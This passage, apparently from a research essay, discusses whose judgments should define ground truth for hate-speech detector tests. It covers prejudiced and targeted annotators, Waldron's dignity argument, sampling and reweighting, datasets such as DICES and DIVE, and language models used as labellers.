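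Individual comments are better evidence of a real difference. One commenter said sarcastically that a man was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. All five control annotators called the comment toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. Another commenter complained that a news story had left out that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators called that comment toxic, and none of the control annotators did. On these two comments, the control pool penalised a complaint about racism and missed an insinuation. Goyal and colleagues picked such examples from the comments with the largest differences, so the examples show what a specialised pool can catch but not how often it does.

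The recruitment may have made the pools more alike than the groups they came from. Candidates answered 50 toxicity questions that had set answers, saw an explanation whenever they were wrong, and needed a score of at least 75%. The recruiting company then chose the highest scorers. People in all three pools had therefore already learned much of the researchers' idea of toxicity.

Finally, Goyal and colleagues trained a detector on each pool's labels and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's detector scored highest at 0.79, followed by the control pool's at 0.75 and the African American pool's at 0.71. On ordinary news comments, the African American pool's detector scored highest at 0.91 and the LGBTQ pool's lowest at 0.87. No pool's labels produced the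 best detector on both tests. The scores also could not show which pool was right, because other people had set the correct answers. As Goyal and colleagues observe, a test set's annotators in effect decide which detector counts as best.

### Whether prejudiced judgments should count

Sap and colleagues found that annotators with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. A few such annotators can change the labels used as ground truth. Suppose unprejudiced annotators call a certain type of racist post hateful 60% of the time, and strongly prejudiced ones 20% of the time. If five unprejudiced people label each of 100 such posts, the majority will mark about 68 as hateful. If a fifth of the annotators are strongly prejudiced, that number falls to about 54, and a detector that flags the 14 posts that lost the hateful label will appear to have made mistakes.

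Whether those annotators should count is a hard question for perspectivism, which keeps differing judgments in the data and uses them in training and testing. Its supporters have shown that disagreement follows patterns and carries information that a majority vote destroys. This evidence can identify the views a tester has to choose between, but it does not establish that every view should help define the ground truth. A survey could accurately find that a tenth of the public considers a slur harmless, even if that tenth were wrong.

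Fleisig and colleagues criticise perspectivist researchers for often not saying whose judgments count. Researchers may also not say whether a task has a correct answer or which disagreements they would accept. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that "painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels for a painting of a bird, but "cat" is not. There is no agreement on which judgments about hate speech are similarly unreasonable. They ask testers to set explicit limits on acceptable disagreement but do not say what those limits should be.

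Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that researchers who treat hate speech as a matter of individual opinion give equal validity to every position on racism or sexism. They also give a reason to distrust some labels. As open prejudice has become less acceptable, people have grown reluctant to call a statement racist when they agree with it, because the word would then apply to them too. On this account, a prejudiced annotator who labels a racist post as not racist is partly defending their own opinion. Moreover, if a test is meant to measure how well a detector protects people from contempt, it makes little sense to let people who hold that contempt help decide what counts as protection.

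The first argument against excluding prejudiced annotators is that they are hard to identify. Fleisig and colleagues separate two meanings of "bias" that researchers often confuse. An annotator is statistically biased if their labels lie far from the average, and socially biased if they are prejudiced against a group. Someone who alone recognises a coded insult is statistically biased, but the average may reflect prejudice. A tester who removes outliers to exclude bigots could therefore remove the best-informed annotators.

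Testers could ask annotators about their beliefs directly, as Sap and colleagues did, but people can hide their views, and high scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated closely with conservative politics. Excluding high scorers would remove far more conservatives than liberals, giving many people good reason to reject the result as partisan. Excluded annotators could also argue that if they are too involved to judge, so are members of the targeted group. A personal stake can distort judgment on either side, though the two situations are not quite alike, because people can want protection from an attack without misreading it.

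A more defensible test screens people by how they label rather than by what they believe. The tester writes a definition, picks clear cases and excludes anyone who gets too many of them wrong. A conservative who applies the definition correctly stays, while anyone who will not label a call to expel all Jews as hateful under it fails, whatever their politics. Goyal and colleagues used roughly this kind of entry test, and they left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying to avoid settling the disputed cases in advance. Whoever writes the answers still decides which labels count as wrong, but publishing the answers lets others object to them, as with a written policy.

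Leaving out prejudiced people is appropriate for tests that apply a standard, but it would falsify the results of a survey of what the public finds hateful, because prejudiced people are part of the public.

### Offence and social standing

The argument so far has been about which people to ask. Waldron's work bears on what they are judging. He defends laws against hate speech as a protection of dignity, by which he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

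1. People need to be able to go about their lives confident that others will treat them as equals. This assurance is a public good, and everyone helps to maintain it.
2. Hate speech attacks it. In Eurozine's *The harm of hate speech*, Waldron imagines the message of a racist poster, which includes the words "you are not wanted" and a warning that the targets will be driven out.
3. The wrong lies in this attack on people's standing. Offence is a different thing, and the law should not protect anyone from it, however deep it goes.

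His main example is Islam. A publication claiming that all Muslims are terrorists attacks Muslims' standing as citizens. An attack on the Prophet or the Koran may distress them just as much or more, but it targets a belief rather than that standing.

Waldron was writing about law, not detectors, but if he is right, an annotator's reaction cannot settle what the label should be. Suppose a Muslim annotator is badly hurt by a cartoon mocking a doctrine but bored by the hundredth post calling Muslims terrorists. A project that asks "Do you find this hateful?" may label the cartoon hateful and clear the post, the reverse of what Waldron's distinction requires.

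Reactions would still be valuable evidence. Waldron accepts that fear, hurt, humiliation and offence are intertwined, and holds that nobody can understand what is wrong with these attacks without understanding the distress they cause. If many Jewish readers find a seemingly innocent phrase frightening, a tester should find out why, and may discover a threat that others missed. The tester would then base the label on the threat, not on the number of frightened readers.

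Cercas Curry and colleagues similarly suggest asking annotators whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group, and recording offence separately. This would catch claims such as "women need to be protected", which many people would not find offensive. But it could also catch posts that mention a stereotype to mock it, such as the sarcastic comment about the man who was not brown enough. Annotators would also need to record whether the post endorses the stereotype.

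Leiter doubts that anyone can reliably separate attacks on people's beliefs from attacks on their standing. Waldron allows people to call the views of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, preposterous, but counts it as defamation to say that its politicians cannot be trusted with public money. Leiter asks why ridiculing everything a person believes would leave that person's standing intact. Annotators would probably struggle to make the same distinction, so a tester who adopts it should expect them to disagree, especially about religious and political posts.

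Leiter also suspects that Waldron has misdescribed the harm, and that racist abuse is wrong because of its cruelty and the psychological damage it does. If so, the reactions of targeted people are much closer to being the harm itself, and their labels deserve more weight than Waldron's argument gives them. Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, argues that people's standing is insecure because others hold them in contempt, and that Waldron has not shown that hate speech, rather than the contempt behind it, does the damage. Annotators can't judge whether a post has made people less equal, only whether it denies their equality.

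The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, rejects the case for legal bans on hate speech. He argues that a government must treat its citizens with equal concern, but that individuals don't owe this to one another, and a government has no right to impose its view of what respect they owe. As an atheist, he is deeply offended by the widespread view that atheists have no basis for morality and so cannot be trusted, but he holds that in a just society he must accept the right of others to hold him in contempt. He also argues that a state weakens its claim to people's obedience when it stops them from opposing its laws in their own words. Weinstein (2017), in *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, applies this argument to laws against discrimination. He thinks these laws could lose some or even all of their legitimacy for people whom a speech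 ban kept from objecting to them.

Waldron answers that the loss of legitimacy is extremely small with proper safeguards, and that bans should cover only settled questions, such as racial equality. Dworkin replies that those questions look less settled than they did decades ago.

Much of this dispute is about what may be done about a post once it is labeled hateful. Dworkin could agree that a post attacks people's standing and still oppose a law against it. His argument concerns governments, so it applies most directly to detectors that enforce the law and less clearly to those that enforce a private site's rules. A tester can take his argument into account by recording whether a post is hateful separately from whether anyone should remove it.

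Dworkin also thinks Waldron's argument covers only the crudest speech, such as comparing people to rats. In his view, the statements that actually spread hatred are more like "They should all be sent back where they came from", which he thinks does not deny anyone's human dignity. If he is right, a ground truth based strictly on dignity would not count as hate speech many of the posts that most concern the people they target. Waldron's imagined poster, whose message is that some people are unwelcome, suggests that he would define hate speech more broadly. A tester who uses the distinction should include such examples in the annotation guidelines, because annotators may otherwise disagree about them as the two philosophers did.

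### Asking people to read attacks on themselves

Relying on annotators from the targeted group places a burden on them that accuracy figures don't measure. Suppose a tester has 1,000 posts attacking one group and wants 20 members of that group to label each post, roughly the number that gave a fairly stable average in the earlier calculation for reclaimed slurs. If 100 members split the 20,000 readings equally, each reads 200 attacks on their own group.

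Fleisig and colleagues warn that this could be an undue burden, especially if the group gets no better service in return. They also see a privacy risk, because the more a dataset records about its annotators, the easier it is to identify them. For an LGBTQ annotator who is not out to family or colleagues, being identified could have serious consequences.

Goyal and colleagues took several precautions. They told annotators that the project used their identity to place them in a pool, and offered a chatroom for support. The recruiting company said it paid at least the minimum wage. They also limited comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 to 30% of the sample. This limit covered only abuse that Perspective recognised, and one reason for recruiting these annotators was to identify abuse it missed.

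Leaving targeted people out would spare them the work but leave the decision to others. A better compromise is for members of a group to help write the guidelines, explain coded terms and label the posts where their knowledge is likely to matter, while other annotators handle open slurs and threats that nobody disputes. They should be able to skip posts and stop without losing pay. The tester should also keep every individual label, so that the next project need not ask people to read the same attacks again.

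### Matching annotators to the purpose of a test

None of these groups has the best claim in every case, because tests serve different purposes.

| Purpose of the test | Whose judgments to use | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a detector follows a platform's policy | Trained moderators, with appeal rulings for disputed cases | Whether the policy is fair |
| Find unlawful posts | Lawyers who apply one country's law and its court rulings | How the detector handles lawful abuse |
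| Predict what the public will object to | A representative sample, including prejudiced people | What a site ought to remove |
| Measure how well a detector protects a group | Many members of that group, with specialists to explain codes | How often it silences other people |
| Measure wrongful flags on a group's own speech | Members of the community that uses the language | How much abuse the detector misses |
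| Moderate one forum | Its members for manners, and the people attacked for posts about outsiders | How the detector would work elsewhere |

A large platform will usually need more than one of these tests, and the scores may conflict. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the posts that moderators call hateful under the policy but only 60% of those that a panel of Muslim annotators calls hateful. If the policy allows most of the missed posts, retraining on more of the moderators' labels would not close the gap. The platform would have to decide whether to change the policy, and it could use the panel's labels to identify which posts to consider.

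## Collecting labels that preserve disagreement

A platform can compare moderators' judgments with those of Muslim annotators only if both groups labelled the same posts and the platform recorded each group's answers separately. Most labelling projects keep only the majority label.

This practice fits the assumption behind a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, that every item has one true but hidden label. The method estimates that label together with each annotator's error rate, so any label that differs from the true one counts as a mistake. Xu and Jurgens date an early challenge to 2015, when Aroyo and Welty questioned whether online workers' labels reflect a single truth. Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that tests should take disagreement into account, and in 2023 Cabitza, Campagner and Basile set out the approach now called perspectivism.

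### What a majority vote leaves out

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. For three collections of texts, labelled for hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same texts. If the majority labels represented everyone equally well, the kappas would be similar. For joy they mostly were, but for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. These figures slightly overstate agreement because each annotator's own label counted towards the majority.

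Since a low kappa can also come from careless work, the researchers compared social groups in the sentiment data, which recorded annotators' race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference. But this difference is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and gender and politics made no significant difference. The study is good evidence that majority votes leave out many individuals, and weaker evidence that they leave out particular groups. Identity may matter more for hate speech than for sentiment, but this comparison did not test that.

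### Choosing the posts

Two datasets from AI safety testing show how to collect judgments without merging them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gathered opinions on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The two datasets contain 990 and 350 conversations, drawn from a collection of about 8,000. In the smaller one, DICES-350, experts judged just over 40% of the conversations harmless and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme.

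*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset for testing image generators. Each of its 1,000 items pairs a written prompt with the image a model produced from it. The researchers wanted 50 items for most combinations of a harm (bias, violence or sexual content) and a topic, such as religion or gender. When they had more than 50, they preferred those on which earlier annotators had split most evenly.

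Choosing posts that earlier annotators disagreed about saves money, because another post that everyone calls hateful adds little information. But this method can only find disputes that those annotators had. If none of them recognised a coded insult, they would all have called the post harmless, and the tester would pass over it. The tester should therefore also choose posts by the group they target, ask members of targeted groups which coded terms to search for, and include a random sample to estimate how common disagreement is on the platform as a whole.

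### Recruiting enough people from small groups

Random recruitment works poorly for small groups even when the annotator pool matches the population. In the earlier example, 10% of the annotators belong to the group a post attacks, and five annotators chosen at random label each post. The chance that exactly k of the five belong to that group is C(5, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from five.

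| Members among the five annotators | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three or more | 0.9% |

Members can decide the majority label by themselves on fewer than 1% of posts. On another 40%, they take part but can be outvoted even if they all agree. Larger random panels are an expensive remedy, because a panel needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member, and 200 to include 20 members on average.

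Oversampling is cheaper. It means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would supply. A tester might give ten of the 20 places on each panel to members of the targeted group. The labels then show how each group judged the post, and the tester can also estimate the view of the whole population by reweighting, which gives each label this weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

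If the group makes up 10% of the population and half of the panel, each member's label has a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and everyone else's has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Suppose that on a panel of 20, eight of the ten members and three of the ten others call a post hateful. The raw share is 11 of 20, or 55%. The reweighted share is (8 × 0.2 + 3 × 1.8) / 20, or 35%. A majority vote on the raw labels would label the post hateful, but the 55% depends on the tester's decision to split the panel evenly and doesn't describe any real population.

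Reweighting makes the estimate for the whole population less precise, because it relies heavily on the ten non-members. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 400 / 32.8, or about 12, so the 20 labels give about as much precision as 12 from a random sample. Adjusting a group's total weight also can't correct for which of its members sign up. If the Muslims on a recruitment website are younger than Muslims in general, the reweighted labels will still overrepresent younger Muslims.

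DICES-350 and DIVE both used quotas for combinations of traits. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 Americans, spread equally over 12 combinations of age and race. They recruited 123, who each labelled all 350 conversations, and kept 104 after quality checks. The racial groups were fairly even, apart from a smaller multiracial group, but 49 of the 104 people belonged to the youngest of three generations. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person labelled about 50 images, divided so that people from nearly every combination labelled nearly every image. Dividing hate-speech posts this way lets members of each group see almost every post without anyone having to read them all.

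Another way to save money is to ask people how a different group would label a post. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, using comments on YouTube videos from American news channels. They compared each political group's majority prediction about another group with the other group's actual majority label. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.25 for Democrats predicting Republicans to 0.35 for Independents predicting either party. They suggest that Independents could stand in for both parties, but 0.35 is low. They also warn that outsiders may miss coded attacks on marginal groups.

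### What DICES and DIVE found

In DICES-350, annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If an annotator answered "yes" to any of them, their rating counted as "unsafe". The company's safety experts also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. It is surprising that the experts chose "unsafe" more often, because annotators needed only one "yes" to do so. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the annotators did not know.

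Latine annotators agreed most among themselves as measured by alpha, but white annotators were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues also report that some traits influenced safety judgments more than others. Homan and colleagues (2024), in a later analysis cited by Pandita and colleagues, found effects of combined traits, which occur when, for example, the difference between women and men varies by ethnicity. DICES-350 provides little evidence about any one combination, because its 104 annotators average between three and four for each mix of race, age and gender.

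DIVE has about 21 people per combination. After adjusting for other traits and the topic of the image, Rastogi and colleagues found that a Black annotator had a 57% chance of rating an image as more harmful than a white annotator did. The chance was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest generation compared with the oldest.

They then divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Age alone made little difference, with the youngest generation scoring 1.04. Black annotators scored 1.12 overall, but 1.39 among those aged 18 to 27, 1.30 among those aged 28 to 43, and only 1.06 among those aged 44 and over. A quota for Black annotators filled mainly with older people could therefore miss much of what makes younger Black annotators' judgments distinctive.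 Of 31 pairs of traits, only the two combining Black annotators with the younger age groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so DIVE gives no general reason to set quotas for every combination.

The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five labels from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each typically flagged 24 to 28 images that the other panel passed, or about 6% of the 450 bias images.

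The wording of the question affected how much disagreement the researchers found. Annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. On the question about others, the figure for Black and white annotators fell from 57% to 53%, and the figure for women and men fell from 55% to 52%. A project that asks annotators to speak for people in general will therefore hide some of the differences it is meant to record.

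DIVE's annotators also found harm in many bias images that annotators trained in safety policy had passed. This seems to be the opposite of the DICES result, but the selection of images explains at least part of it. For 366 of the 1,000 images, only the person who first submitted the image had called it unsafe. Including so many images that the trained annotators had passed will make them look too lenient.

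### More posts or more annotators per post

With a budget of 1,000 labels, a tester could have 1,000 posts labelled once or 50 posts labelled 20 times. More posts cover more kinds of hate speech, while more annotators show how opinion on each post divides. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find which option makes it easier to tell a better model from a worse one:

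1. For each imaginary post, they drew the probabilities that people would choose each label, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. They drew the same number of labels from people, from model A and from model B. Model A used the people's probabilities. Model B used a mixture of 70% those probabilities and 30% noise.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of posts and annotators, and checked whether the test reliably ranked A above B.

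The table gives the smallest budget that succeeded and the number of annotators per post that gave the clearest result at that budget. One measure compares majority labels, and the other, total variation, compares the full spread of labels.

| Dataset behind the simulation | Majority: labels needed | Majority: annotators per post | Spread: labels needed | Spread: annotators per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
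| US toxicity survey | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that testers who care about the majority label should add posts, while those who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten annotators per post.

The high numbers in the last column are a poor guide for testing hate-speech detectors. With 1,000 labels and 120 annotators per post, the test has only eight posts. That is enough in the simulation because model B's noise affects every post, so any few posts will show it. A real detector might handle slurs well but miss coded antisemitism, and eight posts could easily fail to show this. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, the best number of annotators per post for the spread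 measure was only five to seven.

How many labels to collect per item also depends on what the tester measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 labels per item could make comparisons more repeatable on the same budget. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when people rated more documents once than when they rated half as many twice. It compared only one rating per document with two, so it did not test whether ten or twenty would help.

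The simulated budgets are also too low because the simulation, like the POPQUORN analysis, does not account for one person labelling many posts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling the batches in which people had labelled the toxicity survey. The number of labels needed to compare models rose from 500 to 2,500 when using the majority label, and from 500 to 1,000 when using a measure based on the spread.

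A sensible compromise is to split the budget. With 10,000 labels, a tester could have four people label each of 1,000 varied posts, and 40 people label each of 150 posts where group differences seem likely. For each of those 150 posts, half of the 40 labelers could be members of the targeted group. The tester could then use the large set to find which kinds of post a detector misses and the small set to see how opinion divides within and between groups.

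### Recording traits and beliefs with consent

To fill quotas, testers need to know some of the annotators' traits before the work starts, and recruitment websites often already have this information. Testers can ask other questions afterwards. Aroyo and colleagues asked for demographic details after the labelling, in a survey with a "prefer not to answer" option for every question. Asking first might have made annotators think about their identity as they worked. But after an hour of reading abuse, people may answer questions about their beliefs and experiences differently.

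The most useful questions to ask hate-speech annotators go beyond demographics. Earlier studies linked annotators' labels to their religion, their beliefs about racism and free speech, and whether they had been targets of abuse. For posts in African American English, a tester should also ask how well annotators know the dialect. To limit privacy risk, the tester should ask only what the analysis needs. The consent form should list which answers the project will collect and which it will publish.

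### Removing careless work without removing dissent

Some annotators click through without reading, and their answers should be left out of a dataset meant to preserve opinions. Many projects look for these people by measuring how often each annotator agrees with the others, but this can also flag careful annotators who hold minority opinions.

Suppose annotators label 50 posts, and the majority calls five of them hateful. Another ten contain a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognise. A careful annotator from that group who flags those ten and agrees with the majority on the rest has an 80% agreement rate. Someone who marks all 50 posts "not hateful" without reading them has a 90% rate. A tester who excludes everyone below 85% would remove the careful annotator and keep the one who didn't read the posts.

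*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common methods for finding spammers, people who submit labels without doing the work. Many of the methods identified spammers about equally well, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators who disagreed. Spammers' labels were often less random than those of honest annotators, and most spammers had label distributions much like those of good annotators. The methods worked best when they removed only a small percentage of annotators.

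Filtering out annotators can also change a study's conclusions about groups. Pandita and colleagues applied CrowdTruth, a method that scores annotators by their agreement with others, to a sample from the US toxicity survey with at most 1,250 annotators. They removed annotators with very low scores, including 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents. Before the removal, Republicans agreed least among themselves, with an alpha of 0.19 compared with 0.28 for Democrats and 0.29 for Independents. Afterwards, Republicans agreed most, at 0.31. The 12 Republicans may have been careless or held unusual views, and it is impossible to tell which from their agreement scores. In the researchers' YouTube data, the same filter removed similar numbers from all three groups.

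Attention checks are safer if the correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. Rastogi and colleagues included five harmless items, such as a photo of an Irish dog with a matching prompt, and expected annotators to rate them "not at all harmful". People who gave that answer to everything would pass, so the researchers also flagged anyone who chose it more than 35 times. They also flagged people who finished quickly or left almost no comments. A reviewer read each flagged person's answers before deciding whether to keep them. This step is necessary because a tolerant annotator may honestly find most images harmless.

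Several kinds of evidence help to separate error from dissent:

- **Repeated posts.** Someone who gives opposite answers to the same clear-cut post is probably not paying attention. Repeats cannot catch a person who always clicks the same button.
- **Stated reasons.** An annotator who explains what a number means to neo-Nazis has done the work, even if nobody else flagged the post. Such explanations are less reliable now that language models can write them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which used attention tests and written reasons to check a collection of preferences between AI answers, describes the removal of more than 350 people who failed several checks. Suspected AI-written answers were among the grounds for removal.
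- **Agreement among dissenters.** If five members of a group each flagged 10% of posts at random, four or more would flag the same post less than once in 2,000 posts. If this happens often, they have probably noticed something real. Low agreement does not prove the reverse, because communities can be sincerely divided, as the study of reclaimed slurs found.

Testers should also check whom their filter removes. The counts in the DICES paper imply that quality checks excluded 14 of the 61 men in DICES-350 but five of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, since the checks looked for suspiciously fast work and for people who gave every conversation the same label. Aroyo and colleagues kept the excluded annotators' labels in the published data, so other researchers can examine or reverse the exclusions.

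### Publishing and documenting the labels

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which projects publish labels. Suppose three of five annotators call a post hateful:

| What the project publishes | What another tester can learn |
|---|---|
| The majority label | The post counts as hateful |
| The share choosing each label | 60% called it hateful |
| Each person's labels, under an anonymous ID | Whether the same two people also dissent together on other posts |
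| Those labels with annotators' traits | Whether the dissenters share a background or belief |

They recommend publishing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and including annotators' traits when a project can do so responsibly. Each annotator should keep the same ID across the dataset. Without consistent IDs, nobody can measure how strict each annotator is or make the correction that raised the simulated budgets from 500 labels to 2,500.

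Documentation has often been poor. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined social-computing papers that used human-labelled training data and found that only a slim majority gave the number of annotators in any form. A tester should record the exact question and instructions, the source of the posts, the planned and achieved quotas, the pay, how posts reached annotators, and every exclusion. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses how papers report their annotation, including whether they describe filtering and how they resolve disagreements. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) offers a format that software can read, with a field for annotators' demographics, and demonstrates it on DICES.

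The documentation should also include entry requirements, because they exclude people before the work begins. DIVE accepted only people in the United States and Britain who spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, had an approval rating of 95 or above on the recruitment website, and had opted in to studies with harmful content. The people most distressed by such images may never opt in, and quotas and weighting can't recover their missing judgments.

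### Money, privacy and crude categories

DIVE paid each participant $22.50. For the 637 annotators in the main analysis, that comes to about $14,300, or 45 cents per response and $14 per image, excluding website fees and staff time. At the same rate, three labels would have cost about $1.35 per image.

Publishing annotators' traits puts the privacy of small groups at greatest risk. DICES-350 kept 13 multiracial annotators, about two for each combination of gender and generation. Even with names left out, a colleague who knew that one of them had taken part could narrow that person's answers down to a couple of records. A project can publish broader categories, or give the detailed file only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone, but both make it harder for others to check the results.

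Broad categories can also hide the differences researchers want to find. To fill its quotas, DIVE combined the website's "Middle Eastern" and "East Asian" categories into one group called East Asian, so Lebanese and Japanese annotators were counted in the same group. It recruited only men and women because filling quotas for every combination that included other genders was impractical. Prabhakaran and colleagues' comparison left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, whose members included two Middle Eastern people and one non-binary person. Testers can let annotators describe themselves in their own words and keep those answers alongside the quota categories. Later researchers could then regroup people or combine several datasets, though the answers alone would not produce reliable averages for tiny groups.

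## Using language models as annotators

Human panels are expensive, and panelists from targeted groups have to read attacks on their own group. A language model can label a post for a fraction of a cent without anyone reading it. Some testers have a single model label all the posts and treat its labels as the ground truth. Others tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, called a persona, and repeat this with many personas to imitate a varied panel.

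### One model instead of a panel

A model that supplies the ground truth works like the detectors that read a written policy, except that its verdicts become the standard for judging other detectors. The tester needs to:

1. Write the question and definition, and try them on posts that people have already labelled.
2. Run one recorded version of the model, with fixed settings, on every post.
3. Have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, then compare the two sets by topic and targeted group as well as overall.

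In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and model labels for German TikTok comments. They used Llama-3.3-70B to pick out 25,974 comments about immigration from 277,902 on the accounts of six political parties. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B labelled each of these as hostile to immigrants or not, and six paid annotators labelled 5,000 of them. The researchers then trained detectors on the different labels and tested them on comments that at least three people had labelled.

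Detectors trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels did about as well as, or slightly better than, those trained on 3,800 human labels. When trained on nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four detectors clearly beat their human-trained versions. One detector's F1 score, which gives equal weight to the hostile and non-hostile classes, rose from 0.726 to 0.771. A human label cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent.

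This is good evidence for training detectors on model labels, but it doesn't support replacing people in the test, because human labels were the standard throughout and Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential as evaluators.

The wording of the question strongly affected GPT-5.2's labels. People and models answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the comments hostile using these two questions, but 30.2% when asked for a single overall judgment. For comments on welfare and economic competition, the share it flagged was 29 percentage points higher than the share people flagged when it answered the single question, but the gap was less than one point when it answered the two questions.

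Even with better questions, every version of both models flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. This had almost no effect on the overall scores, so a tester who checked only overall agreement would have missed it. The gap matters because criticism of border policy is political speech that a platform may particularly want to leave up.

The human standard in this study was also narrow because the six annotators were mostly white and all lived in Germany. Even a model that matched them perfectly would not show how immigrants judge the comments.

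### Choosing a model is choosing a standard

Another model might have given different labels. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]", using 125 groups. They ran the sentences through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

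Some of this range comes from differences in strictness, which a tester could reduce by adjusting each system's threshold. But the gaps also depended on which group was attacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores than OpenAI's moderation service to attacks on "woke people" (0.54 against 0.42) and lower scores to attacks on Christians (0.64 against 0.81). The systems also seemed to follow different rules about slurs. When a sentence praised people but referred to them with a racial slur, Claude's scores were often near the maximum and OpenAI's near the minimum.

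Fasching and Lelkes had no human labels for these sentences, so their results show that the systems disagree but not which one is right. The sentences were also built from templates, so they lack the context and coded language of real posts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may disagree less. Still, a tester who picks one model for convenience adopts its treatment of slurs, Christians and "woke people" without deciding how each should be treated.

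### When a model grades its relatives

Using a language model's labels as ground truth is also a problem when the detector being tested resembles that model. The two may have learned from similar text or from each other's output, and so make the same mistakes, which the test then counts as correct.

The earlier detector flagged 120 of 1,000 posts, including 80 of the 100 that people called hateful. Suppose a similar model supplied the labels instead, and its labels matched the detector's on 30 of the 40 false positives and 15 of the 20 misses, and people's on all other posts. The model would label 115 posts hateful, and the detector would have flagged 110 of them. Measured precision would rise from 67% to 92% and recall from 80% to 96%, even though the detector had not improved.

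Testing a detector against labels from another company's model may not reveal the errors it learned from its training labels. In the German study, GPT-5.2 flagged border-control comments at a rate 49 percentage points higher than people did, and Qwen3.5 at a rate 55 points higher. If a platform trained a detector on GPT-5.2's labels and tested it against Qwen3.5's, the test would count many of these false alarms as correct.

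Models can also influence a test through the choice of posts, even when people do all the labelling. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2's single-question labels to help select the 5,000 comments for human annotators, so that the sample would include enough hostile ones. Comments that GPT-5.2 had not flagged were therefore less likely to enter the test. People labelled every selected comment from scratch and confirmed only 49% of those the model had flagged, which limits the damage. But relabelling cannot recover hostile comments that the selection left out.

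A tester can check for shared errors by scoring the detector twice on a random sample, once against human labels and once against the language model's labels. If the detector scores much higher against the language model's labels, the two probably share some mistakes.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A single model gives one answer where a real panel would disagree, and personas are meant to reproduce that disagreement. The tester chooses which groups to imitate and describes each persona with a list of traits or a short biography. The model then labels every post once per persona. Before relying on these labels, the tester needs to compare them with labels from real members of each group on some of the same posts. The personas should differ from one another about as much as the groups do, on the same posts and in the same direction.

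Such personas can help little if people's traits are only weakly related to how they label. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in human labels traits explained in ten datasets. Traits explained 10.6% in the large US toxicity survey, which also recorded attitudes and behaviour, and less in the other nine, including 2.9% for offensiveness in POPQUORN. For comparison, traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in 2012.

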